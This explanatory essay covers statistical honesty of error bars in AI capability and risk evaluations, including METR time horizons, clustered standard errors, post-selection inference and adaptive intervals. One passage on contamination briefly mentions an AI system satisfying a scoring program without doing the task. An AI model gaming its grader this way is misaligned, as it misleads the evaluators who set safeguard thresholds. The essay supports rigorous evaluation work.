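# Honest Uncertainty for AI Capability and Risk Estimates When Model Complexity Is Learned from the Data

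## What does an honest error bar on an AI capability or risk promise?

In an AI evaluation, a system attempts a set of tasks, and people or programs score the attempts. The scores are evidence about something wider, such as how well the system writes software or how often it would help with a dangerous request. Estimating that wider quantity from the scores is statistical inference, which means reasoning from a limited set of observations to something nobody observes directly. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) presents all evaluation as an inference problem. It starts from a table with a row for each AI system, a column for each task and a result in each cell. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) adds that a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is evidence of capability only under some theory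 of what capability is, and that most evaluators do not state theirs.

An error bar states how far such an inference may be off. Its width depends on a statistical model, and analysts often use the same results to decide how complex that model should be. Statisticians have studied since at least the 1980s what an error bar still guarantees when the model is chosen this way. The strictest standard in this work is called honesty, which here is a technical term.

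### The running example and its estimand

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, runs them on a suite that, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has held 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For each AI system METR fits a success curve, the probability that the system completes a task as a function of the time a human needs for it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

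$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 50%. $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls with task length. With $\beta = 1$, the system completes 80% of tasks of length $h/4$ and 20% of tasks of length $4h$.

Suppose a system solves 114 of the 228 tasks, or 50%. Whether that figure needs an error bar depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the analyst wants to estimate. There are at least two candidates. NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar questions. If the estimand is the success rate on these 228 tasks, and the system does the same thing on every attempt, 50% is the exact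 answer and needs no error bar. If the estimand is the success rate across the broader population, the 228 tasks are only a sample, and a different sample could have given a different figure. NIST's framework comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which argues for writing the statistical model down explicitly.

Leaving the estimand vague can do more harm than having too little data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, contrasts two readings of "80% success at this length": success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, and average success on a task picked at random from that length. Very hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 21 minutes under the first reading and 0.8 minutes under the second.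 In the comments, METR researchers disputed how METR's own figure relates to these, and a statistician who works with METR got much longer horizons from a similar statistical model but agreed that average success on a random task is the right estimand.

### One error bar, worked twice

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed procedure produces from the data. The procedure's coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the data collection, that the range contains the estimand. The 95% in "95% interval" therefore describes the procedure rather than any single interval, which either contains the estimand or doesn't.

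*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard method for a success rate. With $n$ independent tasks and an observed rate $\bar s$, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one) is $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For 114 successes in 228 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/228} = 0.033$, so the error bar is plus or minus 6.5 percentage points.

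The word "independent" is carrying a lot here. METR's tasks come in roughly 80 families of between 1 and 20 similar tasks, and a system that fails one member of a family will often fail its siblings. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. For pass-or-fail scores it comes to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here $D_c$ is the number of tasks the system solved in family $c$, minus the number it would have solved there at its overall rate $\bar s$. These differences grow large when tasks in the same family succeed or fail together. If there are 79 equal families of about 2.9 tasks each, and the tasks in each family always succeed or fail together, each $D_c$ is plus or minus half the family's size. The squared standard error then reduces to $0.25/79$, the same as for 79 independent tasks. The standard error is 0.056, and the error bar is plus or minus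 11 points.

That is the extreme case for families of equal size, but real clustering can be worse. Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and only 1.1 times on another reading test, RACE-H. Unequal family sizes also widen the error bar. If 5 of the 79 families held 20 tasks each, the other 74 held one or two, and the model passed or failed each family as a whole, the error bar would grow to about 20 points. METR weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of its family's size, which in this hypothetical case brings the error bar back to about 12.5 points. This also changes the estimand from a plain success rate to a weighted one.

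Repeated attempts at a task provide a good deal of information about that task but none about tasks left out of the suite. METR typically runs each task eight times. Treating 1,824 attempts as independent observations would give an error bar of plus or minus 2.3 points, which is too small, and Miller warns against this kind of pooling.

### Bias, and why more data can make it worse

So far the only source of error has been variance, the spread of an estimate over repetitions (the standard error is its square root). When the estimand is a point on a curve, there is also bias, the gap between the estimate's average over repetitions and the estimand.

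Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the success rate on two-hour tasks. Few tasks take exactly two hours, so the analyst averages the results of all tasks between 15 minutes and 16 hours, which is three doublings either side. If the suite spreads its tasks evenly over the roughly 16 doublings between one second and 20 hours, this window contains 84 tasks, and the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points. If the true curve bends gently, with its slope changing by 2 percentage points per doubling with each further doubling, the window average is 3 points away from the true value at two hours, and the nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 91% of the time.

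With ten times as many tasks and the same window, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, but the bias stays at 3 points. Coverage drops to about 59% because the interval is narrower but still centered on a biased estimate. Narrowing the original window to one doubling either side would cut the bias to a third of a point but raise the standard error to about 9.4 points. The right balance between the two errors depends on how sharply the true curve bends.

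Two standard tools help less with this than people tend to hope. One is the bootstrap, which estimates variance by simulation. The analyst draws new data sets from the original, with replacement, repeats the whole estimate on each, and uses the spread of the results as the error bar. METR draws task families first, then tasks, then attempts, so the interval properly accounts for clustering. But every redraw is fitted with the same logistic formula. If the true success curve has a different shape, all the fits will share the same bias, and their spread will not show it.

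To choose between curve shapes by cross-validation, an analyst fits each candidate to part of the data, predicts the rest and compares the errors. METR did this leaving out one task family at a time. A logistic curve with one common slope for all AI systems predicted best, and several quite different curves came close. A low average prediction error across all tasks is useful, but it doesn't limit the error at two hours.

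### Honest coverage

Write $\mathcal F$ for the class of success curves that the analyst regards as possible, $\theta(f)$ for the estimand if the true curve is $f$, and $C_n$ for the interval from $n$ tasks. The interval is honest over $\mathcal F$ if

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ P_f\{\theta(f)\in C_n\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ for a 95% interval. The inner "inf" takes the worst curve in the class at each sample size, and only then does the sample grow. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, use this definition. A stricter version drops the limit and demands the stated coverage at the sample size actually in hand.

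Many published methods guarantee something that looks almost identical:

$$\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ P_f\{\theta(f)\in C_n\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

This is pointwise coverage. The two operations have changed places, and the guarantee is much weaker. Under honest coverage, for any small shortfall we choose to allow, one sample size is large enough for every curve in the class. Under pointwise coverage, the sample size needed depends on the curve and may have no upper limit across the class. Genovese and Wasserman (2007) write it as $n(f)$ in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*. Since the analyst is trying to find out $f$, they cannot know whether 228 tasks are enough.

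In the window example, suppose the analyst narrows the window in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ as tasks accumulate. For any fixed, gently bending curve, the ratio of bias to standard error then shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$, so coverage eventually reaches 95%. A curve that bends twice as sharply needs $2^8 = 256$ times as many tasks to reach the same ratio. If the class includes curves with arbitrarily sharp bends, the pointwise guarantee still holds. But at every sample size, some of those curves have a deep dip at two hours that is narrower than the window, and the interval nearly always misses the true value for them.

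Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*, studied honest regions for a whole curve at once and found a limit on how small they can be. In the setting, as Robins and van der Vaart summarise it, $n$ unknown values are observed with normal noise of known variance, and the values are unrestricted. An honest region for all of them together, measured by average error per value, cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. At that rate, halving the region's size takes sixteen times the data, compared with four times for the error of an ordinary average, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Li also showed that the rate is attainable using estimates that shrink noisy values towards a simpler pattern, but only where that pattern fits the truth well.

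An interval is honest only relative to a declared class of curves, so an analyst can cheat by declaring several small classes. The interval can then be honest over very smooth curves when the analyst assumes very smooth curves, and over rough curves when the analyst assumes rough ones. Robins and van der Vaart note that settling for this removes the difficulty but "appears to contradict the very definition of a confidence set". They require coverage over the largest declared class.

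### Coverage and calibration

People who assess forecasts usually check calibration instead, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged over many statements. Suppose a method's 95% intervals always contain the truth in one group of cases, which makes up 90% of the total, and contain it half the time in the other 10%. Overall, the intervals contain the truth in $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 95\%$ of cases. The method is perfectly calibrated, but anyone with a case from the second group gets a 95% interval that has only a 50% chance of containing the truth.

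Average coverage also depends on the mix of cases. If the share of hard cases grows from 10% to 30%, the same method covers 85% of the time. Such drift is likely in AI evaluation because each new generation of systems comes closer to the limit of what the test suites can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

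Calibration does have one large practical advantage, because anyone with a record of resolved forecasts can check it. No track record can establish honesty, which must hold for every truth in the class, including those that never came up. Honesty has to be proved, and the proof covers only truths in the declared class.

### Complexity parameters, and what a good estimate leaves hidden

A complexity parameter is a number that says how complicated the truth may be. Four of them matter for AI evaluations:

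- Smoothness is how gradually a curve can bend, measured by how many derivatives it has and how large they are. For curves with $b$ derivatives of limited size, Robins and van der Vaart give the best possible estimation error as shrinking like $n^{-b/(2b+1)}$: $n^{-1/3}$ with one derivative, $n^{-2/5}$ with two.
- Sparsity is the number of candidate factors with a nonzero effect. Task length affects success; so might the programming language or the messiness of the instructions. With $s$ active factors out of $p$ candidates, the squared error of a standard method grows in proportion to $s\log p/n$, according to Zhou, Li and Zhou (2019), in *Honest Confidence Sets for High-Dimensional Regression by Projection and Shrinkage*.
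- The number of dimensions is how many separate abilities lie behind the scores. Jo and Wilson describe models from educational testing in which ability is a list of $K$ numbers, and somebody has to pick $K$.
- The contamination share is the fraction of results that do not reflect the ability at all. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, which inflates scores, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains, or a system may have satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. If 5% of results are of this kind, the success rate can be off by 5 points however many tasks there are.

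Analysts rarely know any of these numbers. Zhou and colleagues call sparsity assumptions very hard to verify and, for many data sets, at most a good approximation. This matters less than one would expect for estimation alone, because an adaptive estimator does nearly as well as if the complexity parameter were known, and statisticians have built such estimators for a wide range of problems. It would be natural to attach a short interval whenever the adaptive estimate is smooth.

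The data can't show how large the estimate's error is. One success curve might fall steadily, and another might be identical except for a narrow dip around two hours, slight enough that the 228 results would look much the same under both. A good smoothing method returns nearly the same estimate either way, which is about right under the steady curve and wrong by the depth of the dip under the other. An interval with 95% coverage under both curves therefore has to reach across the dip even when there is none. Robins and van der Vaart, following a remark by Lucien Birgé, describe adaptive estimators as close to the truth without the statistician being able to tell how close. Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, showed that honest intervals for a density at a point cannot in general be shorter when the true density is smooth. Cai and Low (2005), in *Adaptive estimation of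 linear functionals under different performance measures*, proved that in many settings an interval centred on an adaptive estimator must either have poor coverage or be longer than necessary.

Cross-validation does not solve this problem. Suppose the dip covers three tasks that the system always fails, but the smooth curve predicts 50% success on them. Predicting the dip correctly would reduce the average squared prediction error by $0.25 \times 3/228$, or about 0.003. If the three tasks belong to one family, leaving out one family at a time removes all of them before the fit, so no candidate curve could improve its score by fitting the dip.

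Genovese and Wasserman conclude that if the width of an honest band for a whole curve depends on the greatest roughness the analyst is willing to assume, and such assumptions are loosely held and hard to check, then the width is close to arbitrary. This complaint is fair, but it applies at least as much to a short interval that rests on the same assumption without stating it.

### Why thresholds need the stronger guarantee

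*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, describes benchmarks that accurately track capabilities as the foundation for responsible AI governance and risk mitigation. Suppose a developer has committed to stronger safeguards for any system that can complete 60% of tasks of a stated kind, and a new system has solved 114 of 228 such tasks. If the tasks are independent, the interval's upper end is 56.5%, and the system appears to be under the threshold. If the system solves or fails each family of tasks as a whole, the upper end is 61%, and the same results no longer rule out that the system has crossed the threshold.

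Calibration may well be enough for someone comparing dozens of AI systems to buy one, since mistakes in both directions partly cancel and none does much harm. A threshold decision concerns one system, usually a new one unlike those in the track record. Wrongly judging it to be below the threshold can mean releasing it without the safeguards it needed, and good average calibration on earlier systems doesn't undo the harm. The developer may also influence which tasks go into the suite and which curve the analyst fits, so the tenth of cases where the error bar is wrong may not occur at random.

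## What goes wrong when a model is chosen from the data and then treated as known?

Textbook error bars assume that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. Analysts often try several models, keep the one that looks best, and compute the error bar as if they had never considered the others. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, describe how this often happens several times in one analysis. A formal algorithm picks the factors, the analyst adjusts the choice after looking at plots, and someone later decides that a factor predicts too little to be worth measuring. A developer who tries many configurations of an AI system on one benchmark and reports the best score has a similar problem.

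### Pooling a small clean sample with a large biased one

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate $\theta$, an AI system's success rate on a given kind of task. The first estimate, $X$, comes from 228 hand-checked tasks and is unbiased, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. The second estimate, $Y$, comes from a very large set of automatically collected tasks. Its sampling error is negligible, but the tasks may be easier or harder than the intended ones, so $Y = \theta + d$, where $d$ is an unknown bias. We measure everything in standard errors of $X$, so $X$ has standard error 1.

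The analyst first tests whether $Y$ is trustworthy. If $X$ and $Y$ differ by less than 1.96, the difference is not statistically significant, and the analyst reports $Y$ as the answer. Otherwise the analyst discards $Y$ and reports $X \pm 1.96$. Many people would consider this procedure careful.

The error in $X$ is $Z = X - \theta$, which has a standard normal distribution. Then $X - Y = Z - d$, and the analyst reports $Y$ when $|Z - d| < 1.96$.

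If $d = 0$, $Y$ is exactly right, and the analyst reports it 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, $X$ lies more than 1.96 from the truth, so the interval around it misses, and coverage equals the nominal 95%.

Now let $d = 1.5$, which is about 5 percentage points. $Y$ is wrong every time the analyst reports it, so only the interval around $X$ can contain the truth. That requires $|Z| \le 1.96$ and also a gap large enough for the test to reject $Y$. Both hold only when $Z$ lies between $-1.96$ and $-0.46$, so with $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function, coverage is

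$$\Phi(-0.46) - \Phi(-1.96) = 0.323 - 0.025 = 0.298$$

When the bias $d$ is 1.5, the nominal 95% interval covers the truth 30% of the time. For any $d$ between 0 and 3.92, coverage is $\Phi(d - 1.96) - 0.025$, which gives 14% at $d = 1$ and 83% at $d = 3$. Coverage is almost zero for a tiny bias, but that is an artefact of treating $Y$ as exact, and an error that small hardly matters. A bias of 1.5 matters because it raises the average squared error of the reported estimate to about 2.0, twice what the analyst would have got by ignoring $Y$.

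The example is extreme because $Y$ has no sampling error. In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) give a milder example with real data on how much an additional newspaper raised voter turnout in US presidential elections. One estimate, which they treat as unbiased, is 0.43 percentage points with a standard error of 0.14. Another is 0.26 with a standard error of 0.09, but it may be biased if the effect varied between places and periods. A test at the usual 5% level finds no significant difference between the two, so the conventional choice is the more precise one. Coverage under this rule can fall to 67%. It falls less than in the pooling example because the possibly biased estimate is only moderately more precise than the one treated as unbiased.

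### Why a larger sample only moves the danger zone

Testing for bias fails when the bias is big enough to ruin the interval but too small for the test to detect reliably. At $d = 1.5$, for example, the test rejects $Y$ only 32% of the time. The test catches a large bias nearly every time, and a very small bias does no harm. The same applies to any term that an analyst drops from a model because it was "not significant".

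Leeb and Pötscher (2005) argue in *Model Selection and Inference* that this problem does not go away in large samples. Suppose the clean sample grows a hundredfold, to 22,800 tasks, and $Y$ remains as good as exact. The standard error of $X$ falls to 0.33 points. A bias of 5 points is now 15 standard errors, so the test always detects it and coverage returns to 95%. But a bias of half a point is now 1.5 standard errors, and coverage is 30%. The worst-case coverage over all biases never improves, so the procedure has pointwise coverage but is not honest.

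Using a "consistent" selection rule, one that picks the right model with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, doesn't help. Leeb and Pötscher call it a myth that such rules leave later inference unaffected in large samples. BIC, a popular one, amounts here to raising the cut-off from 1.96 to $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 2.3 for 228 tasks and 3.2 for 22,800. At a bias of 1.5 standard errors, coverage is then 18% with the smaller sample and 2% with the larger one. Raising the cut-off makes the rule more accurate when the bias is exactly zero, but it also makes the rule miss more small biases.

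We can't reliably estimate how bad the coverage is and correct for it. Coverage depends on $d$ measured in standard errors, and the only evidence about $d$ is the gap between $X$ and $Y$, which is uncertain by one standard error however many tasks there are. Leeb and Pötscher proved a general version of this in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* and concluded that a large sample does not guarantee a reliable assessment of the precision of an estimate made after model selection.

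The problem is much less severe for point estimates than for intervals. Armstrong and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with a weighted average whose weights depend on the gap. In the newspaper example, the weighted average's mean squared error is at most 44% higher than that of an ideal analyst who knows a bound on the size of the bias. Intervals allow no such compromise, because any interval that is valid for every bias must be, on average, nearly as long as the one from the unbiased estimate alone, even if the bias is zero.

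### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

The analyst could use cross-validation instead of the test. This means leaving out each hand-checked task in turn, predicting its result once from the average of the remaining tasks and once from $Y$, and keeping whichever predicts better. This procedure chooses $Y$ whenever it differs from $X$ by less than about $\sqrt 2 = 1.41$ standard errors.

This is sensible for prediction. The result of a single pass-or-fail task has a variance of about 0.25, and a 5-point bias adds only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the squared error, so relying on $Y$ makes the predictions 1% worse. But the analyst's interval is for an average over many tasks, where the same 5 points is one and a half standard errors. Coverage at that bias is 51%, which is higher than 30% only because the cut-off is lower, and is still far below 95%.

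A bootstrap that keeps the chosen model fixed does not help, because every redraw shares the bias of $Y$. It is much better to repeat the whole procedure, including the test, on each redrawn data set. If $X$ and $Y$ differ by 1.5, about a third of the redraws will choose $X$, so the analyst can see how unstable the choice was. The usual interval takes the middle 95% of the redrawn estimates. When the gap between $X$ and $Y$ is below 3.92, this interval runs from $Y$ through $X$ to a point 1.96 beyond $X$. The interval's coverage at $d = 1.5$ is 93%.

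| Bias, in standard errors of $X$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 1.96 | 95% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 49% | 83% | 95% |
| Cross-validation | 95% | 16% | 31% | 51% | 70% | 92% | 95% |
| Bootstrap that repeats the test | 100% | 69% | 84% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The interval is still not guaranteed to contain the truth, as the 69% shows. It ends at $Y$, and the truth lies just past that end whenever chance puts $X$ on the wrong side of $Y$. The bias in the redrawn data is the observed gap between $X$ and $Y$, which typically differs from $d$ by about a standard error at every sample size. So repeating the selection accounts for how unstable the choice is but leaves the bias unknown.

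### Sample splitting

The simplest fix is to use one part of the data to choose the model and the other part to compute the interval. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that because the two parts are independent, the analyst can treat the chosen model as if it had been fixed in advance. This holds for any method of choosing the model, as long as the analyst never looked at the second part. With AI test suites, that means putting all the tasks from a family in the same part.

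Splitting the data in half makes the interval about 1.41 times as wide, so plus or minus 6.5 points becomes plus or minus 9.2. The model choice also gets worse because it rests on half the data, and a different random split may lead to a different model. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) explains that the first half usually holds more information than choosing the model uses up, and that splitting discards whatever is left.

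In the pooling example, splitting makes coverage of the truth worse. The analyst tests $Y$ against half of the clean tasks and, if $Y$ fails, builds the interval from the other half. At $d = 1.5$, the weaker test rejects $Y$ only 19% of the time, and coverage drops from 30% to 18%. This happens because splitting guarantees a valid interval only for what the chosen model estimates, and $Y$ estimates $\theta + d$.

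### Simultaneous intervals over all candidate models

Berk and colleagues keep all the data and widen the intervals instead. They study linear regression with $p$ candidate factors. A factor's coefficient describes its association with the outcome given the other factors in the model, so its meaning differs from model to model. Counting a separate coefficient for each factor in each model gives up to $p\,2^{p-1}$ coefficients, or 5,120 for ten factors.

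Let $t_{j\cdot M}$ be the error in the estimated coefficient of factor $j$ in model $M$, divided by its standard error. The method finds the smallest multiplier $K$ for which

$$P\left(\max_{M}\ \max_{j\in M}\ |t_{j\cdot M}| \le K\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

and uses $K$ in place of 1.96. The proof takes one line: the largest error in the chosen model can't exceed the largest error in any model. The guarantee therefore holds however the analyst picks the model, including by looking at plots, changing their mind or trying several algorithms and keeping a favourite.

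Making the intervals jointly valid within each model separately would not be enough, because a selection procedure may tend to pick exactly those models in which an interval fails (*Inference post region selection*, 2025). $K$ also cannot be smaller if nothing is known about the procedure, because an analyst who searches every model for the most significant coefficient needs the full value of $K$.

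$K$ depends on how the factors are correlated. If ten factors are uncorrelated and the noise level is known, $K$ is 2.80, which makes the intervals 43% wider than usual. Whatever the correlations, it stays below 4.28, the value from Scheffé's older, more general method. As the number of factors $p$ grows, $K$ can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{\log p}$ or as fast as $\sqrt p$. Limiting the candidate models in advance, say to those with at most three factors, reduces $K$.

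Computation limits how many factors can be handled accurately. Berk and colleagues report satisfactory accuracy from simulation for up to about 20 factors, and they give cruder upper bounds for larger numbers. They also assume that errors are normal with equal variance and that a separate estimate of that variance is available. Pass-or-fail results meet these assumptions only approximately.

### Intervals conditional on the selection

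In *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) require intervals to cover their targets in 95% of the data sets that would have led to the same model. This also keeps the expected share of reported intervals that miss their targets to at most 5%. Their main case is the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

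For a given penalty, they show that the data sets that select a particular set of factors, with particular signs, form a region with flat sides. The analyst then looks at one coefficient and holds the rest of the information in the data fixed. Its estimate follows a normal distribution cut off at two limits, which are set by the edges of the region. The interval contains every value of the coefficient for which the observed estimate would not be surprising under this cut-off distribution.

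A case with one estimate shows the effect. Suppose $W$ has a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard error 1, and the analyst reports it only if it exceeds 1.96. For an observed value $w$, the conditional interval contains every $\theta$ for which

$$0.025 \le \frac{1-\Phi(w-\theta)}{1-\Phi(1.96-\theta)} \le 0.975$$

If $w = 4$, the interval runs from 1.7 to 6.0, close to the ordinary interval of 2.0 to 6.0. If $w = 2.5$, it runs from −4.5 to 4.3, and if $w = 2.0$, from about −90 to 2.3. The lower end drops this far because, given that we see an estimate at all, we would expect almost any low value of $\theta$ to produce one just past the cut-off.

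Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018) proved in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that the expected length of the interval in such cases is infinite. As the estimate approaches the cut-off, the length grows like one over the distance between them, and estimates fall near the cut-off too often for the average length to be finite. Lasso intervals that condition on both the selected factors and their signs always have infinite expected length. Conditioning on the factors alone takes more computation and sometimes gives a finite average, mostly when the lasso keeps nearly all the factors or nearly none.

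The interval can be short most of the time even though its average length is infinite, so this result doesn't make the method useless. But the lengths have a heavy tail, and the length exceeded once in a thousand analyses is roughly ten times the length exceeded once in a hundred. This happens because the analyst reports $W$ only when it falls on one side of a cut-off. If the analyst reports $W$ whenever it is far from zero in either direction, the interval is never longer than 7.84, twice the usual length. Adding random noise to the data before the selection step can also shorten the intervals, but it makes the selection worse and the computation harder.

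Another limitation is that the analyst must be able to describe the selection rule mathematically. The basic lasso version assumes the penalty is fixed in advance, as *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) notes, but people usually tune it on the same data. Simultaneous intervals allow for tuning, according to *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020).

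Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, doubt that conditioning is worthwhile. They show that tests defined on the full set of hypotheses are always at least as powerful as those that select and then condition, including sample splitting. This is a reason to decide early which hypotheses to consider, but it is less useful to an analyst who can't list them or can't compute the full-set test.

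### What the repaired intervals cover

Intervals from sample splitting, simultaneous intervals and conditional intervals, in the forms above, usually cover the best fit within the chosen model. Suppose success depends on both task length and how messy the instructions are, and longer tasks tend to have messier instructions. If the selected model omits messiness, its coefficient on length absorbs part of the effect of messiness. A valid post-selection interval covers this mixed coefficient, which can be far from the effect of length at a given level of messiness.

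Berk and colleagues chose this target because they want to describe associations without assuming that any candidate model is correct, and the best fit within a model exists even if the model is wrong. This is reasonable for description. But a decision about whether a system has crossed a capability threshold depends on the system's actual success rate, which may differ from the rate given by the best-fitting logistic curve at the task length in question.

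Changing the target also makes the problem much easier. Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald, in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, compared several intervals for the best fit within the chosen model and found that even the naive ones, which ignore the selection, deviate only moderately from their stated coverage. In the pooling example, if the target is $\theta + d$ when the analyst picks $Y$ and $\theta$ when they pick $X$, the original procedure covers its target 97% of the time at $d = 1.5$ and never less than 95%, compared with 30% when the target is the truth.

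Kivaranovic and Leeb report that valid intervals for the true parameter exist after selection, but they are large compared with the ordinary interval from the full model, which includes every candidate factor. No other valid method gives uniformly shorter intervals than the full model. In the pooling example, the full model allows for a bias in $Y$, and its interval is $X \pm 1.96$. An analyst who wants a shorter interval has to assume something about $d$.

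Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, propose making that assumption visible by reporting intervals for a range of assumed limits on the bias, along with the b-value, which is the limit at which the conclusion changes. In the earlier case of a 60% threshold and task families that succeed or fail as a whole, $X$ is 50%, its standard error is 5.6 points and its interval reaches just past the threshold. If $Y$ is 52%, relying on it puts the system below the threshold as long as the bias is under 8 points, or about 1.4 standard errors of $X$. The gap between $X$ and $Y$ is 2 points, give or take 11, so the data can't show whether the bias is under that limit. The analyst has to defend the limit from knowledge of how the tasks in $Y$ differ from the intended ones.

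## Can a confidence interval become shorter when the true curve is smooth?

In the earlier window example, an analyst estimated the success rate on two-hour tasks partly from shorter and longer tasks. An analyst who knew that the success curve was smooth near two hours could use a wide window and report a short interval.

Nobody knows in advance how smooth the true curve is, so statisticians would like an adaptive interval, one that is short when the curve is smooth, longer when it is rough, and honest in both cases. Under the usual definitions of smoothness, no such interval exists for the value of a curve at one point. Adaptive intervals do exist for some other estimands, within limits that statisticians have worked out quite precisely.

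### One observation and two possible means

Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, start from a small problem. An analyst sees one observation $X$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a mean of either $\theta_0$ or a larger value $\theta_1$. The analyst has to report an interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 95%, and wants it to be short.

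Only three reports make sense: $\theta_0$ alone, $\theta_1$ alone, or the interval from one to the other. Suppose the mean is in fact $\theta_0$. The analyst may report $\theta_1$ alone at most 5% of the time, because that would be an error. They would like to report $\theta_0$ alone as often as possible, but the same rule also operates when the mean is $\theta_1$, and there it may produce this report at most 5% of the time. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the standard result on the best test between two hypotheses, the best rule is to report $\theta_0$ alone when $X$ is below $\theta_1 - 1.645\sigma$. If the mean is $\theta_0$, this happens with probability $\Phi\left(\frac{\theta_1-\theta_0}{\sigma} - 1.645\right)$. In all remaining cases the analyst needs the full interval, so

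$$E(\text{length}) \ \ge\ (\theta_1-\theta_0)\left[0.95 - \Phi\left(\frac{\theta_1-\theta_0}{\sigma} - 1.645\right)\right]$$

whenever the bracket is positive. The same bound holds if the mean is $\theta_1$.

If the two means are 1.645 standard deviations apart, the cut-off is $\theta_0$ itself, and $X$ falls below it half the time when $\theta_0$ is the true mean. At most 50% of reports can be short and correct, and at most 5% can be short and wrong, so the analyst must report the full interval at least 45% of the time. The expected length is therefore at least $0.45 \times 1.645 = 0.74$ standard deviations, whichever mean is true. The analyst can achieve this minimum for both means with a single rule, reporting $\theta_0$ alone if $X$ is below $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ alone if $X$ is above $\theta_1$, and the full interval if $X$ lies between them.

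The bound is small when the means are very close, because even the full interval is then short. It disappears when they are more than 3.29 standard deviations apart, because $X$ then separates them well enough. The bound matters between these extremes. If the analyst knew that the mean was $\theta_0$, they could report an interval of length zero. The 0.74 is the length they must add because $\theta_1$ is possible, even when it is false.

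If every mean is possible, the analyst can apply the same reasoning to each wrong value and add up the probabilities that the interval contains it. This gives an expected length of at least 3.33 standard deviations, compared with 3.92 for the usual interval. Even an interval designed around a guess that turns out to be exactly right is at most 15% shorter on average.

### A smooth curve and a rough one

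The same thing happens with 228 test results and two success curves. Assume that the tasks are independent and spread evenly over 16 doublings of task length, which gives about 14 per doubling. Consider two systems:

- The first has a steady curve. Around two hours, where its success rate is 50%, the rate falls by 10 percentage points with each doubling of task length.
- The second matches the first up to 32 minutes, where both succeed 69% of the time. Its success rate then falls twice as fast, reaches 31% at two hours, and stays there until about 7.6 hours, where the first curve has come down to the same level.

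The results carry only limited evidence about which curve is true. If $f$ and $g$ are the two curves and each pass-or-fail result has a variance of about 0.25, the best statistic for telling them apart differs between them by

$$2\sqrt{\sum_i \left(f(t_i)-g(t_i)\right)^2}$$

standard deviations, where $t_i$ is the length of task $i$. For this pair that comes to about 1.64, which is the two-mean problem again. An interval for the two-hour success rate with 95% coverage under both curves must contain both 31% and 50% at least 45% of the time. This holds even when the steady curve is true, and an estimate that assumes a steady curve would be very accurate.

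That is the effect of a single rough alternative. Suppose the analyst allows for any curve whose success rate changes by at most 20 points per doubling. Applying the argument to every wrong value in turn, as with the normal mean, shows that an honest interval must have an expected length of at least about 42 points when the steady curve is true. A straightforward honest interval for this class, a weighted average of nearby results widened for the largest possible bias, is about 49 points long. If the analyst could assume that the slope, measured in points per doubling, changes by at most 2 with each doubling, an interval of about 24 points would be enough. Although the steady curve has no bend, an interval that is honest over the wider class cannot have an expected length close to 24 points under that curve.

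### Low's theorem

Low proved in 1997 that more data does not remove this problem. The theorem is about the height of a probability density at one point, and Low notes that the same analysis works for regression, which includes success curves. The analyst assumes that the density's $k$th derivative is no larger than some limit $M$. This limits the slope when $k=1$ and the curvature when $k=2$.

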